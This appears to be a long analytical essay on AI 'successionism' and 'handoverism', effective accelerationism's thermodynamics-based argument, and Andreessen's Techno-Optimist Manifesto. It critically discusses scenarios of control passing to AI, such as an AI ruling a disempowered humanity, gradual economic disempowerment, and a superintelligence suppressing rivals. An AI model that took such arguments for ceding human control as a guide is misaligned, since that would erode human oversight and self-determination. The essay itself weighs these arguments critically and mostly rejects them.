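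In a handover, humanity chooses to give control of its future to AI, whether or not humans survive. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of this in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He considers "true successionism", in which AIs would kill people or trample on their interests, very bad. "Handoverism" is the view that human interests come first and that well-designed AIs in charge might serve them best. Alexander compares the state to a service provider. He argues that we would let robots collect rubbish if they did it more safely than people do, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

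Alexander describes five arrangements, from the mildest to the most extreme. The mildest is meant to prevent tyranny after AI has replaced human soldiers. Today a would-be dictator needs soldiers who will obey him, and many would refuse. Once machines do the fighting, whoever commands them could seize power, so Alexander proposes building military AIs that are loyal to democracy itself and to no human commander. A bolder version would let a perfectly honest AI run for president. In the fifth, which he calls "God", people who have satisfied themselves that an AI is trustworthy tell it to arrange the world as it sees fit. They may be healthy, rich and safe, but they no longer have any control.

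Teslo's essay of 11 November opens with a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He told her that a benevolent AI ruling over a permanently disempowered humanity was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and that it was much better than everyone dying. He thinks a handover is inevitable but doesn't want it, which the label "successionist" hides. According to Parekh's newsletter on "handoverism" (2026), the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the term "successionist" to a much larger audience on 16 November, days before Anthropic first sold its shares to the public.

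On 25 November Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that executives at other companies were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he believed this, in a reply reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He wrote that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, because people should not trade self-determination for efficiency. He also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the Axios report on an old Anthropic slide, revealed in litigation, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is weak evidence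 against the chief executive's explicit denial, because its author is unknown and may have been joking, but it does suggest that the idea was familiar at Anthropic.

Several of those who spoke against a handover compete with Anthropic. Sam Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not be okay with handing society to AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he also urged the whole industry to change course. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told Axios that the view is extremely common in AI safety circles, but added that not everyone who holds it thinks it is good.

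In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball explains how control could pass to machines without anyone wanting it. If a company's AI systems did research, negotiated contracts and made its goods better than any person could, human managers would only slow it down. Its owners would have strong reasons to step back, and competitors would have to follow. Over time the economy might serve machines more than people. This account supports Sutton's prediction about power, but Ball doesn't welcome the outcome and gives no reason to share Sutton's pride in it.

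### Objections and replies

Samuel objects that value is always value *to* someone. People are valuable to people, but the universe has no preference between minds that replicate and minds that are designed. This objection is a good reason to distrust Sutton's appeal to the universe's point of view. Faggella can accept it and keep most of his argument, because a conscious successor would be someone, and its life would have value to it. He needs only the further claim that more and better experience is worth having, whoever has it.

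That claim is harder to accept than it sounds. No decent parent would agree to have their six-year-old daughter replaced with two happier children, even though total happiness would rise. The new children's happiness would be real, but it would do nothing for the girl who lost her life. A successionist may reply that nobody need die early, since humanity could dwindle peacefully while the AIs spread. This proposal is much more defensible, though it would exclude the view of the researcher who was untroubled by the prospect of no human survivors.

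Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in, and Obsolete similarly objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build AGI. Sutton has a partial answer. He told Patel that most people have never had much influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments, and that it would be presumptuous to insist that the future go our way because we were here first. Earlier generations didn't get to approve their descendants either. But people's past powerlessness doesn't justify imposing another irreversible decision on them. Sutton partly concedes this, saying later in the same conversation that it was very important for change to be voluntary. If he means that, succession would be permissible only if people agreed to it, and a large majority might refuse.

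Even someone who would gladly hand over to a worthy successor has to ask what kind we are likely to get. In Ball's scenario, competition favours machines that do the work faster and more cheaply, and consciousness gives them no obvious advantage. Scientists also have no agreed test for consciousness, and a machine trained on human writing could describe a rich inner life whether or not it had one.

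In an example with invented numbers, a successionist values a worthy successor at 100, a future that humans continue to run at 60, and an unconscious machine that displaces us at 0. She should prefer succession only if the chance of a worthy successor is above 60%. If research over the next fifty years could raise that chance from 30% to 80%, she should also want everyone to wait. Faggella replies that this is why people should discuss what makes a successor worthy before one arrives, and his podcast distinguishes futures to aim for from futures to avoid. The reply is fair, but it turns his view into an argument for caution. Anyone who cites it as a reason to build faster is ignoring his condition that the successor be worthy.

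Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the label hides a larger group who reject replacement by alien machines but want to become posthuman themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers. Altman has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for this purpose, and Amodei has written that digital minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres distinguishes people who want ordinary humans and posthumans to coexist from people who want posthumans to replace us, but argues that coexistence would never last because posthumans would have no use for us and would want our resources.

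Torres is right that the boundary is blurred. Moravec described a surgeon transferring a human mind into a machine, and Sutton's argument covers augmented humans as well as AI. Samuel's article also mentions guests who wanted to upgrade humanity, so not all the coverage has ignored them. The argument is weaker when it moves from what people want to what Torres expects to follow. Someone who hopes to live for centuries as software, and wants her neighbours to be free to stay human, may be naive about how that would turn out, but she isn't in favour of extinction. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never publicly endorse extinction either.

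### What the view offers its holders

In their questionnaire item about mattering, King and Hicks ask whether one's existence counts in the grand scheme of the universe. Few outlooks address that question as directly as successionism. On Sutton's account, people alive now are bringing about a new stage in cosmic history, which gives the engineers working on it an enormous role. In her Arena essay, Ginevra Davis extends that role to the whole species. Its subtitle offers "the meaning of life", and Teslo quotes her suggestion that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Effective accelerationists, who in a phrase quoted by Vox have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", can also see themselves as helping the universe progress.

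The view also makes the thought of extinction easier to bear, since something of us would survive in our heirs. It also gives the people who hold it a community. Samuel's hosts knew their opinions were taboo, and a group that applauds views outsiders find repugnant fits the shared narrative and network that Kruglanski and colleagues describe. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit has proposed that such comforts help explain why successionism spreads.

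Not everyone who holds this view claims a grand role for themselves, though. Sutton advised Patel's listeners to focus on their own goals and their families, which they can control far better than the fate of the universe. Teslo's laboratory worker sounded resigned to the future he was helping to build and seemed to take no pride in it.

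## Effective accelerationism's argument from thermodynamics

Sutton's case for succession appeals to the universe's point of view. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began in 2022, wants technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. It claims that physics gives the universe something like a preference. If so, an engineer who builds superintelligence is doing what nature favors, and anyone who tries to slow her down is opposing it.

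The fullest statement of this view is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), by two founders of the movement who called themselves Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work at Google and now runs a chip company, Extropic. He and bayeslord admit to putting the notes together quickly, but the notes contain a complete argument:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and preserves and copies its own structure. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
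2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, the energy available to do work, and turns it into entropy, or disorder.
3. Living things are good at this, and more of them do it faster, which is why life replicates and evolves.
4. Intelligence does the same thing on a shorter timescale, by spotting patterns that help an organism get resources.
5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people. Capitalism moves resources to the most useful of them, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
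6. The universe thus has a bias towards larger and smarter civilisations, which Verdon and bayeslord call its "will".
7. We should follow that will by speeding technology up, and by helping intelligence spread beyond biological bodies and beyond Earth.

### The Crooks relation and England's inequality

Imagine a film of billiard balls rolling to a stop, played backwards. The balls lie still until the atoms in the cloth all happen to push them at once. The laws of motion allow this, but nobody will ever see it, because friction has spread the balls' energy through the table as heat. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique of e/acc's physics, uses this example to explain a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. The Crooks relation connects the heat that a process releases with how much likelier the process is than its reverse. When no outside force drives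 the system, it takes a simple form:

*P*(*x* → *y*) ÷ *P*(*y* → *x*) = *e*^(*Q*/*kT*)

Here *x* and *y* are two exact arrangements of the system's particles. *P*(*x* → *y*) is the probability that a system starting in *x* will be in *y* after a set time, and *P*(*y* → *x*) is the probability of the reverse change in the same time. The system releases heat *Q* to its surroundings, which are at temperature *T*, as it goes from *x* to *y*. Boltzmann's constant, *k*, converts temperature into energy, and *e* is about 2.718.

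If a molecule changes shape and releases 10 *kT* of heat, about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at the temperature of a growing bacterium, the change is *e*^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. If it released only 5 *kT*, the change would be about 148 times as likely as its reverse.

Nobody can track every atom in a dish of bacteria, so England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, extended the idea to conditions that an observer can recognise, such as "one bacterium" and "two bacteria". A journal published the work in 2013. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, writes the inequality in a form equivalent to this:

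⟨*Q*⟩/*kT* + Δ*S* ≥ ln[π(I → II) ÷ π(II → I)]

I and II are the two conditions, each covering a vast number of exact arrangements. π(I → II) is the probability that a system starting in I ends up in II after a set time, and π(II → I) is the probability that it then goes back in the same amount of time. ⟨*Q*⟩ is the average heat released on the way from I to II. Δ*S* is the change in the system's own entropy, in units of *k*, and ln is the natural logarithm. The left-hand side is the total entropy produced.

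If the system's own entropy doesn't change, releasing 10 *kT* of heat permits a forward-to-reverse ratio of up to about 22,000, though the actual ratio may be much lower. The inequality therefore limits how irreversible a change can be for a given amount of heat released. It doesn't imply that a change will happen just because it would release a lot of heat.

The ratio of forward to reverse probabilities also doesn't determine how fast a reaction happens. One reaction might have a 22% chance of happening each second and a 0.001% chance of reversing. A second reaction could be a million times less likely in both directions and still have the same ratio. Firewood, for example, would release a lot of heat if it burned, but it can sit in a shed for years.

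England used the inequality to estimate the minimum heat that self-copying must release. He assumed that an *E. coli* bacterium divides in 20 minutes and that the chemical bonds in its proteins last about 600 years, so two bacteria almost never turn back into one bacterium and its food. He estimated that the bacterium releases less than three times the minimum heat for such an irreversible change. He also compared RNA with DNA, which is far more durable. A self-copying RNA molecule that doubled every hour would have to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. DNA would have to release at least 16, so it could not copy itself at that rate by the same reaction. This may help explain why early life used RNA.

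Physicists take the work seriously, though they disagree about its reach. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, re-derived England's relation by another method and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. One consequence, in his summary, is that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. This is probably the closest the physics comes to the claim e/acc needs, but it shows only that faster growth is possible, not that it will happen.

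Kolchinsky argues that even this goes too far. He accepts the general inequality but denies that it connects dissipation to a replicator's rates of growth and decay. If each replicator copied itself and fell back into its original ingredients at fixed rates, the minimum dissipation per copy would rise without limit as the population grew, but making one more bacterium takes only a finite amount. Real replicators usually decay into waste products instead, which is a separate physical process.

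### From one reaction to the whole universe

Dissipative adaptation comes from England's later work, which compares how likely a driven system is to reach each of two possible end states. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes the four factors in his formula. An end state is more likely if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if the system can more easily get back from it, if reaching it dissipates more energy on average, and if the different ways of reaching it dissipate similar amounts. More dissipation therefore makes an outcome more likely if everything else is equal, but the other three factors can outweigh it.

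The formula applies to a system that gives off heat to its surroundings while an outside source does work on it. The Earth is such a system, since it absorbs sunlight and radiates heat into space. Verdon and bayeslord apply the idea to the universe as a whole, but it doesn't fit there because, as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy.

Even for planets, dissipation is a poor guide to where life will appear. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the sun, so it receives and radiates roughly as much solar energy in total, yet nothing lives there. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it lands on a tree or on bare soil. To predict whether a planet will develop life, scientists have to study its chemistry in detail, as they would have done without the formula.

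If the universe favoured whatever produced the most entropy, it would favour black holes far more than civilisations. The critique calculates that dropping a bacterial colony's nutrients into any realistic black hole would produce far more entropy than letting the bacteria grow on them. Someone who wanted to maximise entropy should therefore want to throw the Earth into a black hole, which Verdon obviously doesn't want.

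He and bayeslord avoid this conclusion by changing the goal partway through. In step 2, matter turns free energy into entropy, but when they later describe the will of the universe, civilisations turn free energy into "utility". Thermodynamics has no term for utility. A litre of diesel releases the same energy whether it runs a hospital generator or burns in a ditch, and people prefer the hospital because of what they value.

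England has been more cautious than his admirers. In a 2015 paper, quoted by a commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, he wrote that dissipative adaptation should seem "too simple an idea to be true", and gave reasons why the reality is more complicated. His 2012 paper is also hard to reconcile with a cosmic will. He wrote that a physicist can attribute no more agency to a bacterium's atoms than to the atoms in the sugar it eats, and that replication exists only relative to an observer who decides what counts as a copy. He thinks this kind of physics can help explain how life began, and defended that view against the physicist Brian Miller in the magazine Inference. But a theory of how life began could be correct and still have no implications for capitalism.

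### Fisher's theorem and the case for variety

Verdon and bayeslord also cite Fisher's fundamental theorem from biology, which they state as the claim that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They conclude that society should preserve variety and avoid heavy regulation.

Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem is narrower. Natural selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the *additive genetic* variance in fitness, which is the part of the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes and that parents reliably pass on. If the total variance is 0.05 but only 0.01 of it is additive genetic, selection adds 0.01 to average fitness per generation. A drought that subtracts 0.02 over the same period would then leave the population less fit, despite its variety.

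Companies don't have genes, but firms do copy some of the habits of successful competitors, so a looser version of the idea is reasonable. A country that allows many experiments will probably find better products than one that allows few. However, fitness in Fisher's sense means leaving more descendants, and an addictive app or a fraud can spread very well. Selection also needs survivors. When one airline in a hundred fails, its passengers move to the others, but if one AI project in a hundred kills everyone, no population remains for selection to improve.

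### From what happens to what we should do

Even if the universe did tend towards larger and smarter civilisations, that would not mean we should help, just as Sutton's prediction did not mean we should help it come true. As David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, facts alone can't tell us what we ought to do. Step 7 therefore needs a premise like "we should promote whatever nature favours", and few people believe that. A reader commenting on Verdon's notes gave the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. Nature also favoured high infant mortality for most of human history, and we were right to fight it.

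The e/acc reply is that resistance won't work. Verdon and bayeslord call accurate control of something as chaotic as society "practically impossible", and argue that an adaptive society will eventually outperform one that stands still. They add that life and intelligence need new sources of energy beyond the solar system to last. This is a better argument, because most people want civilisation to survive. But it no longer depends on any claim about what the universe wants, and it leaves open whether racing to build superintelligence makes survival more likely. People who fear an existential catastrophe also want civilisation to last, but think racing makes that less likely.

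The reply is hard to reconcile with a call to action. If acceleration will happen whatever people do, the movement's parties and manifestos are unnecessary, and regulators are harmless. If regulators can slow AI down, then the outcome depends partly on human choices, and we can ask which choice is better. A commenter on *The slow death of the accelerationist* (2026) adds that regulators are part of nature too. If thermodynamics explains markets, it should explain safety laws in the same way, so it gives no reason to call only one of them natural.

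Verdon could answer that the outcome is inevitable but its timing is not, and that sooner is better. The gain from speed may then be very small. If intelligent life flourishes for a billion years, starting ten years earlier adds a hundred-millionth to the total. People who would otherwise die of disease in those ten years have a much stronger reason to want speed, but that reason is medical, and Amodei can give it without making any claim about the universe.

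He could also make the weaker claim that nature only makes some outcomes more likely than others. This is closer to his wording, since he and bayeslord write about probability. But if the outcome is uncertain, efforts to speed up progress and efforts to slow it can both change the result.

### The claim that unconscious machines would lose

Verdon and bayeslord devote one line of the notes to the risk of "zombie" superintelligences, which would be highly capable but have no experiences. They write that nobody needs to worry about these because they would be at a disadvantage against conscious ones. Earlier they say that consciousness "is posited" to emerge once intelligence passes a certain scale.

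The claim matters because Verdon considers himself a "post-humanist" and expects intelligence to leave biological bodies behind to reach the stars. For someone with that outlook, losing humanity is less of a loss if conscious machines carry on. Ruth turned down her job offer because the expected loss, 10% of 100 points, was larger than the expected gain of 9. If she came to think conscious machines would make up for 80 of those 100 points, her expected loss would fall to 2 and she would accept. But if the machines turned out not to be conscious, the loss would be the full 100 points.

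The claim has some support from evolution, which produced conscious animals. This suggests that consciousness was either useful or a by-product of something useful, at least in brains. But evolved brains are made of neurons, and engineers may find other ways to produce the same abilities without consciousness. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without needing to experience anything. Thermodynamics can't resolve the question, because none of its quantities measures experience.

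The claim also assumes that conscious and unconscious systems would compete on fairly equal terms. A zombie superintelligence that arrived first and prevented anyone from building a rival would never face the competition that is supposed to eliminate it. Even if the claim were correct, most of the danger would remain, since a conscious machine could also kill us. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes a similar point about the whole argument, noting that nothing guarantees that the best possible replicator is us and not a mindless machine making paperclips.

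### How the theory supplies meaning

Verdon argues that the laws of thermodynamics give history a direction, although people looking for a purpose usually find those laws bleak because they predict that the universe will eventually run down. He treats bacteria, markets and AI as stages in one process, which King and Hicks would recognise as a source of coherence. The theory also provides purpose. The notes describe working directly on the technologies that would free intelligence from biology as one of the best ways to help civilisation grow, so by this account an engineer who improves a chip is helping to bring consciousness to the stars.

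Some of the movement's language is openly religious. Verdon and bayeslord define e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process", and they expect that process to lead to a "technocapital singularity", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Land. Kevin Roose, in *The Automation Race*, described a San Francisco nightclub party in November 2023 where hundreds of people danced beneath a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". A start-up handed out flyers that read "the messenger to the gods is available to you". In October 2026, *Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității*, a blog post on the site of the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, still presented the movement as a new religion.

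This evidence doesn't establish that people believe the theory because it appeals to them. "Faith" may mean confidence, as when an investor has faith in a company. Verdon is a trained physicist and may have found the argument convincing before he found it inspiring. Jokes are also common in the movement. Verdon, its best-known founder, named himself after Jeff Bezos, and Roose traces the movement's origins to a cheeky response to effective altruism, whose followers try to do the most good with their money and time and often warn about AI.

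Many supporters may not have needed the physics to find e/acc appealing. The commenter who raised the point about regulators thought Verdon's theory was the most substantial part of e/acc's writings, but too deep for most of his followers. *The slow death of the accelerationist* describes a mixture of start-up founders, far-right personalities and venture capitalists, united mainly by rebellion. Rebelling against the government can also make life feel meaningful, but its appeal differs from that of serving the cosmos.

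### The case without the physics

A supporter can defend much of the programme without the argument from thermodynamics. According to Roose, e/acc's adherents think that AI's benefits far outweigh its harms. If AI could speed up medical research, every year of delay would mean more deaths. Regulators tend to be too cautious because people who die when a drug arrives late are much less visible than the victims of an accident.

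The notes also contain an economic argument that does not depend on entropy. Officials see only part of an economy, receive information that gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and make rules based on simple models of a complicated system. If the people at the top are corrupt or mistaken, everyone below them suffers, whereas a bad decision by one company mostly hurts that company. Verdon and bayeslord would rather let many firms discover how to use a new technology, and even imagine an archipelago of small states with different systems of government competing for members.

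This is a good argument about most products. It is weakest where a company's mistake mostly hurts other people or where nobody can undo it, and these are the cases that worry people about superintelligence. A firm that releases a dangerous system may earn the profits while everyone shares the risk.

The political argument is about power, and even a pessimist about AI should take it seriously. The party Roose attended was called "Keep AI Open", and e/acc supporters generally want developers to publish AI software so that a few large corporations can't control it. Rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow could put superintelligence in very few hands. Someone who opposes central control for fear of a permanent tyranny is also trying to reduce existential risk. But publishing a powerful system also gives it to people who want to do harm.

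Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares the worry about power but favors more caution. He debated Verdon on *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast posted in April by the venture capital firm a16z, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen lists e/acc writers among his patron saints. Buterin spoke for d/acc, which the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes as accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Much of this debate does not depend on whether the universe has a will.

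### The movement and Extropic up to 2026

The movement's public profile peaked in 2023 and 2024, when supporters added "e/acc" to their names on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, among the people it attracted. Forbes revealed Verdon's identity in December 2023. By 2026, *The slow death of the accelerationist* argued that the movement was mostly dead because believing in AI no longer set anyone apart. AI had become an ordinary part of working life, and students who once raved about new models now worried about finding jobs.

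*What is up with e/acc*, another essay from 2026, asks whether the movement ever mattered much, and one reader said that it "was a brief meme, which died". The essay suggests that journalists wanted a colourful opponent for people worried about AI and found one in e/acc. A recent documentary, *The AI Doc*, gave Verdon perhaps more screen time than any other optimist, and the podcast Manifold recorded an interview with him for another film, *Machine God*.

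A commenter on *The slow death of the accelerationist* suggested instead that e/acc faded because it got what it wanted, a technology industry free to build. American politics lends this some support. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused effective altruists of caring more about shrimp than families. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed organisations tied to effective altruism for a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. E/acc supporters had often mocked "doomers" years earlier. However, opposition to regulation is much older than e/acc and has wealthier backers, so the administration could easily have reached the same position without it.

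Verdon has been building hardware at Extropic, whose chips draw samples from probability distributions by using the random fluctuations of transistors, which ordinary chips suppress. In July 2026, Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million to help deploy its first production-scale chip, the Z1, and manufacture a successor, the Z1.5, in the United States. The letter is non-binding, and the funding depends on further negotiations and on the company meeting its targets. In the announcement, Extropic praises the government as an early customer and investor in Silicon Valley, which contrasts sharply with the distrust of top-down planning in the 2022 notes.

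The technology is still hard to judge. In July, IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reported that Extropic and MIT researchers claimed their design could make some AI calculations up to 10,000 times more energy-efficient. The researchers had run simulations, and a commercial chip seemed years away. In September, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) claimed a smaller gain, of over 100 times, for models like those behind today's chatbots.

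Effective accelerationism began by praising dissipation, but Verdon, its founder, now sells chips that are supposed to dissipate less, promising "more intelligence per watt". He can reconcile the two because cheaper computing may lead people to do so much more of it that total energy use rises. His company also gives him a commercial reason to want AI to grow quickly, although he was making the cosmic argument before the government offered to fund his chips.

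## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and the builder as hero

Verdon's theory treats engineers as participants in a process that began long before them, while Marc Andreessen treats them as heroes. Andreessen helped develop Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies. On 16 October 2023 he posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which is about 5,000 words long, on the firm's website. It covers technology in general, with a short passage on AI, and consists largely of sentences that begin "We believe".

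### A lie, a birthright and a quest

"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" opens by claiming that "we are being lied to" by people who say technology takes our jobs, ruins the environment and threatens our future. Andreessen writes that they want us to denounce our "birthright", by which he means our intelligence, our control over nature and our ability to build a better world. He thinks people properly glorified technology for hundreds of years, until recently, and says he has come to "bring the good news".

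In a passage headed "Becoming Technological Supermen", Andreessen calls on builders to undertake the "Hero's Journey", a plot that the scholar Joseph Campbell found in myths from many cultures, in which someone leaves home, survives an ordeal and returns with something of value. In Andreessen's version, builders rebel against the status quo, "conquering dragons, and bringing home the spoils for our community". Under "Technological Values" he praises "ambition, aggression, persistence, relentlessness", along with courage and free inquiry. In "The Enemy" he first says that the enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, but his targets soon include bureaucrats and experts he calls "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable".

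Andreessen calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", which makes it closer to the treasure than to one of the dragons. He mentions Frankenstein and the Terminator only as myths that haunt people's nightmares. His plot therefore includes no danger that the heroes create themselves, and a reader who accepts it may see a warning about AI as one more obstacle to overcome. The warning could still be wrong. The doctors who eradicated smallpox could have told their story in the same way, and they were right to continue.

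The manifesto contains both triggers in Kruglanski's theory, a loss of significance and an opportunity to gain it. It first tells readers that others have taught them to be ashamed of something they should be proud of, and then that they can do something heroic about it.

### The debt to Marinetti

Andreessen paraphrases what he calls "a manifesto of a different time and place", without naming it. He writes that beauty exists only in struggle and that technology "must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". The original is the Futurist manifesto of 1909, in which the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti celebrated speed, machines and war. Marinetti's line was about poetry, which Andreessen replaced with technology. In 1919 Marinetti helped write the founding programme of Italian fascism. Bodil Carlsson, a columnist for the Swedish left-wing paper Internationalen, compares the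 two manifestos and calls Marinetti an inspiration for fascism.

The borrowing was deliberate, since Marinetti also appears in the list of "patron saints" at the end of the manifesto. It shows that Andreessen likes the Futurist idea that struggle is beautiful, but not that he is a fascist. He names authoritarianism and statism among his enemies, wants liberal democracies to be strong, and also honours Adam Smith and Bertrand Russell as patron saints.

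The idea that struggle is beautiful could still affect how a builder weighs danger. Suppose Ruth values success at 10 points, but adds a point for every percentage point of risk she has to face. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, success is worth 20 points to her, and she accepts the job. She would accept it at any risk up to about 27%, compared with 9.1% without the added points. Within that range, evidence of greater danger would make success more attractive to her. Nothing in the manifesto suggests that Andreessen reasons about AI this way, because he doesn't describe AI as dangerous.

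### The economic case

Much of the manifesto is an argument about growth, and its core is strong. An economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. Populations are falling in many rich countries and resources are limited, so Andreessen concludes that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. Better technology lets people make more with less, which lowers prices, and a lower price works like a pay rise for everyone who buys the product. He wants intelligence and energy to become so cheap that all physical goods cost as little as pencils.

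Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else. He therefore calls innovation "inherently philanthropic". This is a good reply to the claim that inventors get rich at the public's expense.

But Nordhaus's figure is an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century, and a few AI companies might keep a much larger share. It also describes only how gains are divided, not how likely a disaster is. Losses can be divided just as unevenly, because a company can lose no more than it owns. If its system did $10 trillion of damage, other people would bear nearly all of it.

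The claim about jobs is weaker. Andreessen relies on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by specializing in what she does best and buying the rest from others. He writes that in a free market this "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". The principle implies that people would still have something to trade, but it doesn't guarantee them a good wage. If an AI could do a bookkeeper's annual work for $500, few employers would pay her much more.

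Fortune (2026) describes a study by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that sorts participants in the debate about AI and work into the "alarmed", the "patient" and the "excited", and counts Andreessen among the most excited. The camps differ mainly in their predictions, such as how fast AI will improve and whether new jobs will appear in time. Three hundred years of rising wages support Andreessen's prediction but don't prove it.

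### Whether Andreessen argues that the risk is low

Andreessen puts "existential risk" first in a list of names for what he calls a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. The list also includes "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He thinks many of the campaign's ideas derive from communism. He doesn't estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe here or give a reason to think it is low. His history is also doubtful, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the term well known in a 2002 paper, was an enthusiast for using technology to enhance human beings.

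Andreessen also claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". Delay may indeed lead to deaths, and how many is central to the case for accepting the risk. But he counts only the deaths from going slowly. If AI might also kill people, delaying it for testing could save lives. We can't tell whether a delay would save lives or lose them without some estimate of how likely each outcome is.

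He comes closer to an argument about probability when he attacks the Precautionary Principle, which in its strict form forbids a new technology until someone shows it is safe. He believes it would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire, and blames it for stopping the construction of nuclear power stations. His examples suggest a reasonable inference from history. Suppose people have introduced a hundred major technologies. None has wiped us out, but if each had carried a 3% risk of doing so, our chance of surviving them all would have been only about 5%. The typical risk was therefore probably below 3%, well under the 9.1% at which Ruth would turn the job down.

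The inference has two weaknesses. Only survivors can look back on such a record, so it is less reassuring than it seems. The record is also evidence about AI only if AI resembles the earlier technologies, none of which could make plans of its own. Andreessen himself expects an "intelligence takeoff" that will raise our abilities to "unimagined heights", which suggests that AI will differ from earlier technologies such as the electric light.

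Elsewhere he says he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse", because he thinks change happens only at the margin. This is hard to reconcile with a takeoff, but he has since developed the idea. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarises a podcast in which he argued that, in a messy world of eight billion people, utopians and doomers are both "too optimistic about the pace of change". If he is right, people will have more time to notice and fix problems, which is a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk. But cures would also spread more slowly, so a short delay would cause fewer deaths and the charge of murder would be weaker.

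### The ressentiment diagnosis

Andreessen then attributes his opponents' disagreement to ressentiment, Friedrich Nietzsche's term for the bitterness of people who lack power and console themselves by condemning those who have it. He calls it a "witches' brew of resentment, bitterness, and rage" that causes them to hold mistaken values, and he offers to help them out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain".

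This is a debunking argument. To succeed, it would need evidence that resentment produced these people's beliefs and would have done so whatever the facts were, and Andreessen provides none. Resentment is also a poor explanation for the warnings of Altman and Amodei, who have had very successful careers building AI. Andreessen's June 2023 essay, which likened belief in AI risk to a cult, had also tried to explain the belief by its appeal.

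A critic could easily apply the same diagnosis to Andreessen, who opens his manifesto with a grievance and later denounces a long list of enemies, but that would be no better as an argument.

### What building offers the builder

Andreessen is unusually open about motives in the manifesto. He writes that wealth, fame and revenge are "fine as far as they go", but that the satisfaction of building something new, the companionship of a team and becoming a better version of oneself are "more fulfilling and more lasting". He wants people to build "something greater than oneself", and hopes to make the great industrialists of the past "proud of us today". The hope of earning a place beside them is close to what King and Hicks call mattering, while companionship is closer to feeling important to other people.

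Like OpenAI's early recruiting pitch, the manifesto is better evidence about its readers' motives than about Andreessen's. His firm makes money when talented people start companies, so he has a commercial reason to present building as noble.

Andreessen's own account of his thinking is not very helpful either. Futrelle (2026), in *Marc Andreessen's Dangerously Unexamined Life*, reports that he claims to practise "zero" introspection, or as little as possible, and regards self-examination as an invention of about 1910. Futrelle concludes that this conveniently spares him questions of conscience, but the remark doesn't prove that.

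The Techno-Optimist Manifesto argues that the "ultimate moral defense of markets" is that they give peaceful work to ambitious people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions". This is an old and respectable argument, and many conquerors would have done less harm in business. But it assumes that the business they enter is much safer than an army, and people who fear superintelligence dispute that building AI is.

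The opposite of Andreessen's hero is Nietzsche's "Last Man", a contented creature who avoids all risk and believes he has discovered happiness. Andreessen calls the Last Man an enemy, but a world in which everything costs as little as a pencil could produce many of them. He rejects a universal basic income because it would turn people into "zoo animals", and insists that people are meant to be useful and proud. If AI did most of the useful work, many people would lose the source of meaning he values most. He answers that human wants are infinite, so there will always be more jobs, but this is his weakest economic claim, and his account of a meaningful life depends on it.

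### Masters of technology

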